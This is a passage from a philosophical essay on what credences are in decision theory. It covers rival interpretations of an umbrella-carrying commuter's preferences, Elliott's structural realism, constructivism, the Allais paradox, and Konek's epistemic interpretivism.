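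Watching her learn doesn't distinguish the two interpretations either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely to be broadcast before rain as before a dry day, and she revises her credences by Bayes' rule. We say her credence in rain rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, which is above 0.4, so we predict that she will now take the umbrella. The other interpreter says it rises from 0.6 to 0.75. With his utilities, leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.25 × 17.5 = 4.375 and taking it is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10.5 = 4.875, so he also predicts that she will take it.

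Savage's theorem excludes this interpreter only because it is restricted to utilities that don't vary from state to state. The commuter's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms whichever interpreter is right about her, so we can't tell from the axioms whether her utilities vary in this way.

A third interpreter adds an attitude to risk. In *rank-dependent* theories of utility, which the economist John Quiggin and the philosopher Lara Buchak among others have developed, an agent doesn't have to weight an outcome by her credence that it will happen. Suppose an option yields a better outcome x if E happens and a worse outcome y otherwise. Its value is

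u(y) + r(c(E)) · (u(x) − u(y)),

where c is her credence function and r, the *risk function*, turns a credence into a weight. The agent starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the weight she gives to her chance of getting it. If r leaves every credence as it is, the formula gives the option's expected utility.

Suppose this interpreter gives the commuter a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in a dry day, with a risk function that turns 0.2 into 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.7. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Taking it is worth 6, since the outcome is the same either way. On this interpretation she is more confident of a dry day than we thought, but she underweights high chances of a better outcome and overweights low ones. Her preferences among all nine of Savage's acts are the same as before.

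With only two states, credences of 0.2 and 0.8 obey the laws of probability. In Savage's full theory, which has infinitely many states, no other probability function ranks all events in the same order as hers, so this interpreter has to use credences that break those laws. He could square every probability and use a risk function that takes the square root. In both cases he agrees with us about which events she thinks are more likely but disagrees about how confident she is in them.

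### Weak realism and its critics

Zynda considered the reply that b is only p on another scale. If so, at most the properties that p and b share are real, and he thought that anyone who gives this reply should extend it to every function that can be combined in some way with some representation of value to produce the same preferences. He argued that these functions all rank events in the same order of confidence but needn't be additive, so on this approach degree of belief "becomes a purely ordinal notion". It would be a fact about the commuter that she is more confident of a dry day than of rain, but not that she is 7/3 times as confident. Zynda combined this *weak realism* with Maher's view that probabilities and utilities are a device for interpreting preferences.

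Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, objects that "in some way" is too permissive, because any way of recovering the same preferences would then count as another way of describing the same credences. If we include the state-dependent rival, even the order of confidence differs, since one interpreter ranks rain as more likely than a dry day and the other ranks it as less likely. Elliott allows that Zynda may have meant "qualitative" by "purely ordinal", which could include more than order, but other philosophers have usually taken him to mean order alone.

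Alan Hájek took the opposite view in 2008. He treated p and b as real competitors and asked why we should privilege the probabilistic one. He gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply to the suggestion that choosing between them is a matter of convention. Kolmogorov's axioms define probability, and by those axioms "a non-additive measure is not a probability function".

This is true of b, but Elliott replies that it doesn't settle anything about the commuter. He suspects that credences are patterns of connection between neurons, which we identify by how they relate to evidence and behaviour. Functions only represent them. Probabilism requires, roughly, that some probability function accurately represents a rational person's credences. A probability function could accurately represent the commuter's credences even if b does too. Hájek's reply works only if there is at most one correct way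 to put numbers on her credences, and he gives no argument for that. Elliott's reply seems right, and it also weakens Zynda's objection to probabilism. If b is p in another notation, the existence of b is no evidence that the commuter's credences are not probabilistic.

James Joyce defended a view between these in *The Value of Truth* (2015). He was answering Colin Howson's criticism of accuracy arguments for probabilism. These arguments recommend probabilistic credences on the ground that they are closer to the truth. They measure the distance by representing truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and Howson objected that nothing privileges those numbers. Joyce replied that Howson had misunderstood how we measure degrees of confidence. He restated the laws of probability, and the accuracy argument, in a form that doesn't depend on which numbers stand for truth and falsehood.

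Zynda's function, b, illustrates how we can describe credences without the usual numbers. It gives 10 to a certainty and 1 to an impossibility, so rain, at 3.7, is (3.7 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.3 of the way from impossibility to certainty. The original function, p, also puts rain 0.3 of the way up. Elliott reads Joyce as suggesting that any linear transformation of p (multiplying by one number and adding another) represents the same credences. If so, b would represent the same credences as p, but this leaves open whether we could use a scale that is not linearly related to p.

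Stefánsson (2016) is closer to Zynda. He holds that comparative beliefs, such as the belief that a dry day is likelier than rain, are primitive and psychologically real, and that numerical degrees of belief are not. On this view, the basic demand of probabilism is that a person's comparative beliefs satisfy certain constraints. Stefánsson can still allow that "twice as confident" makes sense. The last section used a lottery to narrow down the commuter's credence in rain. If she thinks rain exactly as likely as a win for one of 300 tickets in a fair lottery of 1,000, and a train strike exactly as likely as a win for one of 150, her comparative beliefs already support the claim that she is twice as confident of rain as of a strike.

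Comparisons between people are harder for him. Suppose the commuter has a neighbour with the same utilities but a credence of 0.45 in rain. Considering only the weather, both rank an impossibility lowest, then rain, then a dry day, then a certainty. Yet the neighbour is more confident of rain, and he takes his umbrella because leaving it is worth only 5.5 to him. Stefánsson has argued that comparative beliefs can explain such differences. Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that this explanation is inadequate and that there are good reasons to think no view of this kind can succeed. He proposes that confidence is a dimensionless quantity, as a proportion is. We can compare the proportions of two cakes that people have eaten without choosing a unit.

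A lottery with 1,000 tickets would distinguish the commuter from her neighbour, because she would rank rain as less likely than a win for a given set of 400 tickets, and he would rank it as more likely. But this assumes that they are equally confident about the tickets, which is itself a comparison between people. We could justify the assumption by saying that both divide the same total confidence evenly among the tickets. It is hard to see how her ranking and his could imply that the totals are the same.

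### Measuring length by multiplication

Elliott's own answer to Zynda begins with three kinds of realism. *Numerical realists* hold that at most one set of numbers correctly represents a person's credences. Elliott thinks many students assume this when they first meet decision theory. The assumption is natural if we imagine the agent doing sums with particular numbers in her head.

*Scalar realists* think the unit of credence is up to us, as it is for most physical quantities. Almost everyone accepts that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, because we can change them without changing the commuter's preferences. By the same reasoning, nothing about her corresponds to the difference between credences of 0.3 and 0.7 and credences of 3 and 7. The second pair makes both options worth ten times as much, 70 for leaving the umbrella and 60 for taking it, so their order stays the same.

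Scalar realists don't accept b, because putting it in the ordinary formula changes her preferences. Suppose that taking the umbrella is worth 6.8. The expected utility of taking it is then 6.8, and she leaves it because leaving it is worth 7. If we used 3.7 and 7.3 in place of 0.3 and 0.7, taking it would be worth (3.7 + 7.3) × 6.8 = 74.8 and leaving it 73, so she would take it.

*Structural realists*, including Elliott, reply that this test is unfair because when we change how we represent a quantity, we often have to rewrite the laws that include it. Elliott uses length as an example.

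When we join a 2-metre rod to a 3-metre rod, we normally add the numbers to get the total length. But we could also assign each rod the number 10 raised to the power of its length in metres. The rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and the joined rod would measure their product, 100,000. A point would measure 1, and doubling a rod's length would square its number. The rods themselves would be unchanged, and the new scale would carry the same information as the old one. Otto Hölder already knew in 1901 that we can represent length this way.

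Hooke's law says that the force needed to stretch a spring is F = k·x, where x is the distance stretched in metres and k is the stiffness of the spring. If we measure the distance on the multiplicative scale and leave the equation alone, it goes wrong at once. An unstretched spring has x = 0 but measures 1 on the new scale, so the equation would give it a force of k. We have to rewrite the law. If M = 10^x is the new measure of distance, and we convert force in the same way, the law is

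10^F = M^k.

This equation expresses the same law as before. For a spring with a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre, stretched by 3 metres, M is 1,000 and M^k is 1,000,000, so F is still 6.

We can do the same with the commuter. If we replace each probability p with 10^p, her credences become about 2.00 for rain and 5.01 for a dry day. The credence that one of two incompatible things will happen is now the product of their credences. Certainty is 10, which is 2.00 × 5.01 before rounding. To value an option, we raise each credence to the power of the corresponding utility and multiply the results. Leaving the umbrella is worth 2.00^0 × 5.01^10 = 10^7 and taking it is worth 2.00^6 × 5.01^6 = 10^6, where the exponents 7 and 6 are the original expected utilities.

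The new numbers don't even have to increase with her confidence. We could use a scale of doubt, on which each proposition gets 1 − p. She would then have a doubt of 0.7 about rain and 0.3 about a dry day, and we would value her options by multiplying each utility by 1 minus the doubt. A doubt of 0.7 about rain is the same opinion as a credence of 0.3 in it, though the two scales put rain and a dry day in opposite orders. So Zynda's principle that only shared properties are real is too strict, because two scales can represent the same quantity even if their numbers share hardly any properties.

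### Elliott's test

If we may change both the numbers and the rule, why not also accept the state-dependent and rank-dependent rivals? Elliott answers by comparing whole theories, not single descriptions of the commuter. For him, a decision theory includes a way of valuing options, the claim that preferences follow those values, and a specification of which credence and utility functions are allowed. Expected utility theory allows any probability function to be combined with any utility function. He takes this to express the causal claim that credence and utility are independent factors that together determine preference.

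In the simplest case, the theories have the same number of independent factors, and those factors apply to the same things (credences to events, for example, and utilities to consequences). Two such theories have the same structure if they meet two conditions:

- *Matching numbers*: there is a one-to-one conversion for credences and another for utilities, and each depends only on the number we start with. If 0.3 becomes 3.7 when the proposition is rain, it becomes 3.7 for every proposition, and for every agent.
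- *Matching preferences*: a credence function and a utility function generate a set of preferences in one theory exactly when their counterparts generate the same preferences in the other.

The multiplicative version of expected utility theory passes. We convert each credence by raising 10 to its power and leave utilities alone, and each pair of credence and utility functions then generates the same preferences as its counterpart. The less conspicuous rules have counterparts too. For example, the rule that probabilities can't be negative becomes the rule that credences on the multiplicative scale can't be below 1. Zynda's function and multiplication by 10 pass in the same way.

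The state-dependent rival is not just the original description in different numbers. Elliott agrees that expected utility theory is the special case of state-dependent utility theory in which each consequence has the same utility in every state, but the rival description of the commuter falls outside that case. No conversion that depends only on the number could match the two descriptions either, because having her hands free is worth 10 in the original, but 5 in rain and 17.5 on a dry day in the rival.

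Only the condition of matching numbers excludes this rival. An interpreter can apply the factors 0.5 and 1.75 to every utility function the commuter might have had. He can also convert any credences she might have had by dividing her credence in rain by 0.5 and in a dry day by 1.75, then rescaling so that they add up to 1. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.6 and 0.4, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 become about 0.78 and 0.22. Any of the converted credences can still be combined with any of the converted utility functions, and the preferences always match. If the observers of the robot Robo had read its "des" settings in this way, they would have concluded from their experiment that its "bel" state was a credence of 0.6 in rain, not 0.3.

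The condition is reasonable for Elliott's purpose. Someone who says that the prize is worth more to the commuter on a dry day seems to be making a claim about her rather than choosing a scale. But his test relies partly on judgment. In an appendix, he notes that artificial ways of matching up the things the two theories assign numbers to might permit other conversions. He sets these matchings aside as curiosities because he can't think of a sensible one.

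The rival rank-dependent theory has three factors where expected utility theory has two. Elliott considers two ways of relating the theories. On the standard reading, an expected-utility maximiser is someone whose risk function has no effect. The rival then describes a different person, whose attitude to risk affects what she does. On the other reading, a credence function and a risk function are two components of what expected utility theory represents by one probability function. The rival then adds detail about how the commuter comes to have a credence of 0.7 in a dry day, and the 0.8 is only one of the components of that credence. A rank-dependent credence of 0.8 is not another name for an ordinary credence of 0.7 on either reading.

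We could, however, use 0.8 as another name for 0.7 and 0.2 as another name for 0.3, and convert the numbers back before calculating expected utilities. The arithmetic would be the same as in the rank-dependent theory. But here the conversion would only be part of our notation, whereas in the rank-dependent theory it represents something about the commuter that could vary while her credences stayed the same. So we can't tell what a number represents without knowing the theory in which it occurs.

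The table lists the alternatives to credences of 0.3 and 0.7, and shows whether each kind of theorist thinks they describe the same state of mind as those credences.

| Credences in rain and dry | Numerical realist | Scalar realist | Structural realist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, ordinary rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.7 and 7.3, Zynda's rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.00 and 5.01, multiplicative rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
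| 0.2 and 0.8, with a risk function | No | No | No | Yes |
| 0.6 and 0.4, with state-dependent utilities | No | No | No | Yes |

### What is real and what is convention

If structural realism is right, we choose by convention to give certainty the number 1, to add the credences of incompatible propositions, and to use higher numbers for more confidence. It would also be a mistake to look inside the commuter for a quantity that has to lie between 0 and 1.

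She is more confident of a dry day than of rain, and this is not a convention. Neither is the ratio of 3 to 7 between her confidence in rain and in a dry day, although how we calculate it depends on the scale. We subtract 1 from each of Zynda's numbers, which gives 2.7 to 6.3, and we compare the logarithms of the multiplicative numbers. Both calculations give 3 to 7. Elliott counts more than the order as real because credence trades off against utility in determining preferences. The neighbour, whose credence in rain is 0.45, also thinks a dry day more likely than rain and has the same utilities, but he makes a different choice.

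The realist must also hold that her credences are independent of her utilities, in the sense that the same opinion about rain could accompany different desires. Someone who hated getting wet could share her credence of 0.3 and take the umbrella. Desires can still influence beliefs. A wishful thinker may become more confident of a dry day because she wants one, but even then her credence and her desire can contribute separately to what she prefers.

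Elliott disagrees with Zynda and Maher here. He denies that having preferences that maximise expected utility is enough for having probabilistic credences, so the commuter whose preferences come from separate habits may not have such credences.

By Elliott's test, the state-dependent and rank-dependent interpreters disagree with us about the commuter, but the test doesn't settle which of us is right. Since we all predict the same preferences, a realist has to look for other evidence. If the commuter had read that it rains on three days in ten at this time of year, and knew nothing else about the weather, that would be a reason to ascribe a credence of 0.3 rather than 0.6. A constructivist doesn't need such evidence, because on that view the interpreters have described the same preferences in different ways and there is nothing further to be right or wrong about.

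## Whether credences are nothing more than patterns of preference

A constructivist thinks that once we know all of the commuter's preferences, we know everything about her credences. Many economists work as if this were true without committing to it. An economist who wants to predict umbrella sales has data on what people buy at different prices and after different weather forecasts. If a model with credences and utilities fits the data, he may see no reason to ask whether anything in the buyers' heads resembles the model.

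### Economics without minds

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended the standard economic use of utility against colleagues who wanted to test economic theories with brain scans. On their account, a utility function is an index of how a person ranks her options, so saying that she maximises utility only describes what she chooses. That description makes no claim about her brain, so evidence about her brain can't refute it. The economist who reviewed the essay for Econlib (2006) was mostly critical but agreed that we can dismiss a supposed refutation without examining the evidence if the evidence concerns something the theory makes no claim about.

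Suppose a neuroscientist scans the commuter's brain and finds nothing that varies with the probability of rain. An economist of this school would still keep the credence of 0.3 in his model as long as it predicted her choices, because he claims only that she chooses as if she had that credence. His view is about what economists need to study, and it is compatible with almost any view of what credences are.

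Burkhard Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that even in economics, a theory founded only on choice is incomplete, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. He concludes that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choice.

Another objection is that we can't describe a choice without mentioning beliefs. Suppose the commuter owns two umbrellas and picks one up without noticing that it has a hole. If the theory implies that she prefers a leaking umbrella to a sound one, it is wrong. If we say instead that she chose an umbrella she thought was sound, we have relied on one of her beliefs. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman have used cases like this against the theory of *revealed preference*, on which preferences are patterns of choice.

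Johanna Thoma answers them in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists need a limited mentalism when they specify the options, since they have to describe what the agent takes herself to be choosing between. But preferences can still be patterns of choice among options described in this way. This is a good defence of the economists' method, but it doesn't support constructivism about credences, because the method takes the belief that the umbrella is sound as an input rather than deriving it from the agent's choices.

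### Maher's interpretation of preferences

Maher goes further than the economists and holds that the commuter really has the credences that are part of the best interpretation of her preferences.

The view has much in its favour. People ascribed opinions to each other for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. If we learned that the commuter's brain worked quite differently from everyone else's, few of us would conclude that she had never had an opinion about the weather. Maher can explain why, since the discovery would not change the best interpretation of her preferences.

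It is less clear what makes an interpretation of someone a good one, apart from fit with her preferences. Maher declined to list all the criteria. We need some further criterion to exclude interpretations that fit her preferences perfectly using other numbers or other rules, like the one on which she expects rain but cares more about her comfort on dry days. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, takes Maher to hold that it doesn't matter whether an assignment of credences also makes sense of her opinions about what is likelier than what. Elliott suggests that Maher could appeal to other criteria when several interpretations fit her preferences equally well. Lewis used a person's evidence as well as her choices. But the more weight we give to evidence, the less accurate it is to say that her credences are only a pattern in her preferences.

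### A monk with opinions but no preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that someone could have credences without any preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but won't bet on it because he is indifferent among all things. They concluded that if such a monk is conceptually possible, no account that ties degrees of belief conceptually to preferences can be right.

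Elliott divides the monk into two, Zee and Zed. Zee has a credence of 0.3 in rain and Zed has a credence of 0.6, but both value every outcome at 5. Each monk therefore assigns a value of 5 to taking an umbrella, to leaving it, and to any bet they could be offered. They have the same preferences despite their different credences, because both are indifferent between all options. Telling them more about the weather would not help us tell them apart, since both would remain indifferent whatever they learned.

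Some philosophers reply that the monk is impossible, because surely even he would rather see an end to suffering than be kicked in the shins. Elliott thinks the monk is possible, but also shows that the problem doesn't depend on him. Consider a gambler who cares only about winning, and who has preferences only about bets on whether the day will be sunny, overcast or stormy. There are eight such bets, from one that wins in any weather to one that always loses. She would rank them in the same order whether her credences in the three kinds of weather were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 or 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. So although she is far from indifferent, her preferences don't determine which credences she has.

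Savage's theorem excludes the gambler by requiring infinitely many states and a ranking of every function from states to consequences, the assumptions his critics find hardest to believe. Elliott quotes James Joyce, who called the way such theories obtain unique representations mostly "smoke and mirrors".

Elliott therefore agrees with Eriksson and Hájek that a person's preferences at a given time don't always settle her credences. He doubts that many people ever thought otherwise. The statistician Peter Walley, for example, described beliefs as behavioural dispositions, but he later required only that beliefs *entail* such dispositions, and added that there may be more to them. Ramsey's first axiom and one of Savage's postulates each imply that the agent prefers something to something else, so neither theorem applied to the monk, who has no such preference. Maher could respond to the monks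 by saying that there is no fact of the matter about which credences a monk has, or by using something other than preferences to settle which credences those are. Elliott finds the second response more plausible.

His own answer extends the experiment on the robot Robo, in which observers kept the "bel" compartment fixed and varied "des". We should ask what the monks would prefer if their opinions stayed the same and their desires changed. If both had the commuter's utilities, Zee, who shares the commuter's credence of 0.3 in rain, would leave the umbrella, as the commuter does. Zed would take it, because leaving it would be worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him, while taking it would be worth 6.

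For any two people with different credences in a proposition p, we can choose utilities that would give them different preferences. Let outcome A have utility 1, outcome B utility 0, and outcome C a utility equal to the first person's credence in p. With these utilities, the first person is indifferent between getting C for certain and getting A if p is true and B if not, but the second person is not. Elliott concludes that someone could characterise credences entirely by their connection with actual and possible preferences and still allow that the monk is possible. If so, Eriksson and Hájek's conclusion was too strong.

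The method assumes that we can give both monks the same desires. If utilities may vary with the weather in any way we like, then any pattern of preference that Zee could come to have with a credence of 0.3, Zed could have with a credence of 0.6, and the test no longer distinguishes the two monks. Elliott acknowledges that he needs some restriction, and claims only that the result is plausible for theories that resemble ordinary expected utility theory.

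More seriously, a constructivist can't use this answer. To ask what Zee would prefer if he came to care about getting wet and *his opinions stayed the same*, we need something about Zee that could stay the same. It can't be a pattern in his preferences, because he has none. Elliott supposes it is an inner state, probably of the brain, so his reply to the monk is functionalist.

The constructivist must deny that Zee and Zed differ. This is not too implausible for the gambler, since we could say her credence in a sunny day is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.45. It is much harder to accept that two monks have the same opinions because neither cares about anything, when one is sure he is looking at Everest and the other is sure he is looking at K2.

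### Other effects of confidence

David Christensen objected in 2001 that the credences of people with ordinary preferences influence much that they do without choosing to. A party guest may make a good impression because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he doubts he will succeed. Elliott adds the placebo effect and the way beliefs change in response to what we see. Given so many connections, Christensen finds it "highly suspicious" to define credence by just one of them.

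Constructivists could reply that the habits that lead the guest to bet on her own popularity also make her more relaxed. But then her habits explain her success, and her credence only summarizes some of their other effects, such as her betting. We ordinarily say that she did well *because* she was confident, and that would be false if this reply were right.

Elliott agrees with Christensen that other effects belong in any full account of credence, but he doesn't think they are all equally important. He imagines a state of belief with just three causal roles, weighted 3, 2 and 1 by importance. An inner state counts as that state of belief if the roles it fills have a total weight of at least 4 and no other state does better. The first role is then necessary, because the other two add up to only 3, but it isn't sufficient, because its own weight is also only 3. Elliott thinks that influencing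 preferences is like the first role. He could accept a credence that had nothing to do with placebos, but not one that had no influence on preferences.

He gives two reasons for this. First, when preference and evidence conflict, we interpret each other by preference. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there were one, we say that she believes in the werewolf. Second, he thinks the connection with preference best explains why credences have numerical structure. We can calculate a credence from the value of a bet, but we have no comparable way to calculate how much more relaxed a guest should be when her confidence doubles.

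Meacham and Weisberg give a case that points the other way. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless, yet would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Their behaviour is like the child's, but we don't conclude that they believe the cockroach is dangerous. Elliott could reply that we have looked at too few preferences, since the same people would bet a large sum that the cockroach won't hurt them. This seems right, and it suggests that preferences, when we consider enough of them, are very good evidence of credences. It does not show that credences consist of preferences, which is what Christensen denied.

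### Inaccurate or uninteresting

Anyone who uses a representation theorem to say what credences and utilities are must connect the functions in the theorem with the beliefs and desires of actual people. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this connection is an empirical claim, we have no good reason to believe it and often have reason to think it false. If it is a definition, they argue, it is uninteresting because it doesn't tell us about the beliefs and desires we wanted to understand.

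The simplest empirical claim is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the resulting functions describe their credences and utilities. Much of the evidence against it comes from a type of paired choice devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included a version in *Prospect Theory* (1979), asking people in Israel to imagine the following options, with prizes in Israeli pounds. Each problem had 72 respondents.

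| Problem | Option | Prizes | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,500 with probability 0.33; 2,400 with probability 0.66; nothing with probability 0.01 | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 2,500 with probability 0.33; nothing with probability 0.67 | 83% |
| 2 | D | 2,400 with probability 0.34; nothing with probability 0.66 | 17% |

Most people chose B in the first problem and C in the second. Let u be the utility of money, with u(0) = 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must have

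u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400),

and if we subtract 0.66·u(2,400) from both sides, we get

0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500).

But if she also prefers C to D, then

0.33·u(2,500) > 0.34·u(2,400),

which is the exact opposite. No utility function for money satisfies both inequalities, however strongly she dislikes risk. Anyone who chose B and maximised expected utility would have gone on to choose D, so we would expect about 82% of the answers to the second problem to be D. The actual figure was 17%.

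The second problem is the first with a 0.66 chance of 2,400 pounds removed from both options. By Savage's sure-thing principle, removing something the options share should not affect anyone's preference between them. Here it does, apparently because the removal turns a certainty into a gamble.

A defender of expected utility can save the theory by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had 2,400 pounds for certain, because she will regret her choice. Suppose the utilities are 10 for 2,500 pounds, 9.7 for 2,400 pounds, 0 for nothing, and −1 for nothing with regret. Then A has an expected utility of 3.3 + 6.402 − 0.01 = 9.692, slightly less than B's 9.7, and C has 3.3, slightly more than D's 3.298, so the popular choices, B and C, both maximise expected utility.

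Some people may really care about regret in this way. But Meacham and Weisberg warn against making this move whenever behaviour doesn't fit the theory. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Others give in to temptations they know are against their interests. If we adjust a person's utilities to fit every such impulse and bias, utility is only what remains of her preferences after we factor out belief. It no longer represents what she wants in the sense that lets us say she failed to pursue it.

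One could retreat to the claim that people *approximately* maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility theory, predict human preferences better, though they acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of people. One could retreat further and claim only that *if* someone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the theorem would describe her credences and utilities correctly. There is no evidence for or against this claim. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if human beings were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Perfect utilitarians might instead have great willpower, or be friends with everyone, and we can't learn which from psychology.

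The other horn of the dilemma is to make the connection true by definition, by stipulating that a person's "credences" are the probabilities that the theorem assigns to her. Since most people's preferences violate the axioms, most people would then have no credences in this sense. Those who did have them would automatically maximise expected utility, so there would be no point in telling them that they ought to. We might instead advise people to acquire preferences that satisfy the axioms, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that this doesn't tell anyone which option to take. The commuter could follow the advice by leaving the umbrella, which maximises expected utility for someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain, or by taking it, which does so for someone with a credence of 0.5.

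Konek argues that we can first say what theoretical role a set of numbers must play to count as someone's credences, and then prove that the numbers from a theorem play it well. We therefore don't have to choose between an unsupported empirical claim and a stipulation. On one such account, credences encode the prices at which a person would buy and sell bets, and Konek notes that this account doesn't require exact credences. Suppose a person knows only that an urn holds ten balls, each red or black, and that between three and seven are black. She might pay up to £3 for a bet that pays £10 if she draws a black ball, but sell it only for £7 or more. Her credence is then a range from 0.3 to 0.7, although her preferences are too incomplete for Savage's theorem to apply.

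This answers the charge of triviality, since it takes argument to show that the numbers play the chosen role. It helps less with Allais. Maher doesn't require a perfect fit, so he can ascribe credences to Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, but he has to say which interpretation of them is best. An interpreter who uses a version of prospect theory will predict their choices better, while one who uses expected utility theory will represent them as more rational, except for one mistake. These interpreters may ascribe different credences to the same person. We can't tell from the preferences alone whether making sense of someone is more a matter of predicting her or of finding her reasonable.

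### Explaining choices and giving advice

Franz Dietrich and Christian List think that the success of theories about beliefs and preferences is a reason to accept that these states are real. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), they compare mental states to electrons and electromagnetic fields. Physicists don't observe electrons directly, but they believe in them because their best theories refer to them, and they don't treat "electron" as shorthand for readings on their instruments. Similarly, an economist's theory can be about more than choices even if choices are the main evidence for it. If our best explanations of choice refer to beliefs and desires, we have the same kind of reason to believe in them.

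This argument needs decision theory to be explanatory. Meacham and Weisberg's evidence doesn't necessarily undermine it, because the rivals that predict choices better than expected utility theory still use belief and desire. Elliott describes most of them as expected utility theory with additions, such as a risk function or non-additive probabilities. So the argument better supports the claim that people have *some* graded states of belief and desire than the claim that these are exactly a probability function and a utility function. Dietrich and List also reject explaining behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states, so they are not arguing for explicit encoding.

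Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the comparison with physics and still doubt that economists need such explanations. Samir Okasha, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), argues that how we should interpret the theory depends on what we want it to do. If we want it to describe and explain behaviour, he thinks it is better to regard credences and utilities as psychologically real. If they only represent the commuter's preferences, saying that she left the umbrella because leaving it had higher expected utility comes close to saying that she preferred to leave it because she preferred to leave it.

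Okasha argues, however, that we need the reading on which credences and utilities merely represent preferences if we want to say how people *ought* to choose. Suppose that the commuter's utilities are real strengths of desire. Why should she multiply them by her credences and add up the results, instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst outcome? The traditional answer is that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the theorem shows that we can then represent her as maximising expected utility. But the theorem shows this only for utilities defined by the representation. If her utilities are strengths of desire that we can identify independently, it doesn't show that she should maximise *their* expected value.

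Okasha therefore identifies a problem for one side, and Meacham and Weisberg identify a problem for the other. Someone who treats credences and utilities as mere representations can defend the norm of maximising expected utility by defending the axioms, but the norm then requires only that the commuter's preferences be coherent. Someone who treats credences and utilities as real can tell the commuter what to do this morning, given what she believes and wants, but needs an argument for the expected-utility rule that doesn't rely on the theorem alone.

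### Primitive credences and comparative confidence

Eriksson and Hájek concluded from the failure of the existing accounts that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept on which we can base our theory of rational belief and decision. A primitive concept is one that we don't define in other terms. We can still say a lot about it, for example that credences usually respond to evidence and influence choices. A concept can be primitive even if the thing it refers to is not. For most of history, people couldn't define water in terms of hydrogen and oxygen, but it was still made of them. So we can accept Eriksson and Hájek's proposal and still think that some state of the commuter's brain is her credence in rain.

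Their proposal handles the monk easily, since nothing in the concept of credence requires him to have preferences. It is less helpful in explaining the numbers we assign to credences. Elliott thinks that whatever gives someone a credence of 0.6 rather than 0.5 should help to explain why we can measure credences as we do. Even if we take the concept as primitive, we still need to explain what it is for someone to be twice as confident of rain as of a strike.

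Others start from comparative confidence. Savage defined it by preferences between bets, so for him it still reduced to preference. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce took it to be a judgment that does not reduce to preference. As Konek notes, they can allow two people in a state of nirvana to be indifferent to everything and still disagree about which things are more likely than others.

Comparative confidence may also not be enough. Konek describes someone who is about to have two blood tests and has an opinion about which of any two possible results is more likely. Both sets of credences in the table agree with all of her comparisons.

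| Results of the two tests | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 11/36 | 20/64 |
| Only the first positive | 22/36 | 33/64 |
| Only the second positive | 1/36 | 4/64 |
| Both negative | 2/36 | 7/64 |

In the first set, her credence that the second test will be positive is 12/36, or 1/3. If she learns that the first test is positive, it becomes 11/33, also 1/3, so she regards the first test as irrelevant to the second. In the second set, learning that the first test is positive raises her credence from 24/64 (0.375) to 20/53 (about 0.377), so she regards the first test as very slight evidence about the second. If comparisons of likelihood are the only real attitudes she has, there is no fact about which of these is her view. One way out is to include more attitudes in the basis, such as judgments that one result is evidence for another.

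Konek's own proposal, epistemic interpretivism, keeps the structure of Maher's view but replaces preferences with comparative beliefs. An assignment of numbers counts as a person's credences if it makes the best sense of her opinions about what is likelier than what. He regards the numbers as estimates of truth-values (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), but nobody needs to have made these estimates. His example is a grandmother who predicts the weather from the feeling in her bones and the behaviour of cows. If a weather app gives rain this evening a probability above 50%, its estimates recommend her opinion that rain is likelier than not. But her opinion would make just as much sense without the app, because it is enough that some rational set of estimates would recommend it.

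Of the estimates that recommend her comparative beliefs most strongly, the best are those that come closest to being rational. Konek leaves open exactly what recommending is. One option is that estimates recommend comparative beliefs if anyone who judged those estimates best would be rationally required to have those beliefs.

The order of the conditions matters when a person's opinions are incoherent. Suppose the commuter thinks that rain together with a train strike is likelier than rain. No probability function agrees with her, since a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. But estimates of 0.3 for rain and 0.31 for rain with a strike do recommend her opinion, and they are closer to rational than estimates of 0.3 and 0.9. So we can ascribe credences to her that break the laws of probability, and the claim that rational credences obey those laws is not trivial. Konek's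 view therefore avoids Meacham and Weisberg's objection that accounts based on a representation theorem either fail to apply to irrational people or make the norms of rationality true by definition.

He still has to answer Elliott's objection to Stefánsson, that we may not be able to tell from comparisons within one person's mind whether she is more confident than someone else. He also takes comparative beliefs for granted, as attitudes that don't reduce to preferences. His interpreters begin with a commuter who already thinks a dry day is more likely than rain, and they work out which numbers to give her. They don't address what makes it true that she thinks so.

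## Dennett: beliefs as patterns that make behaviour predictable

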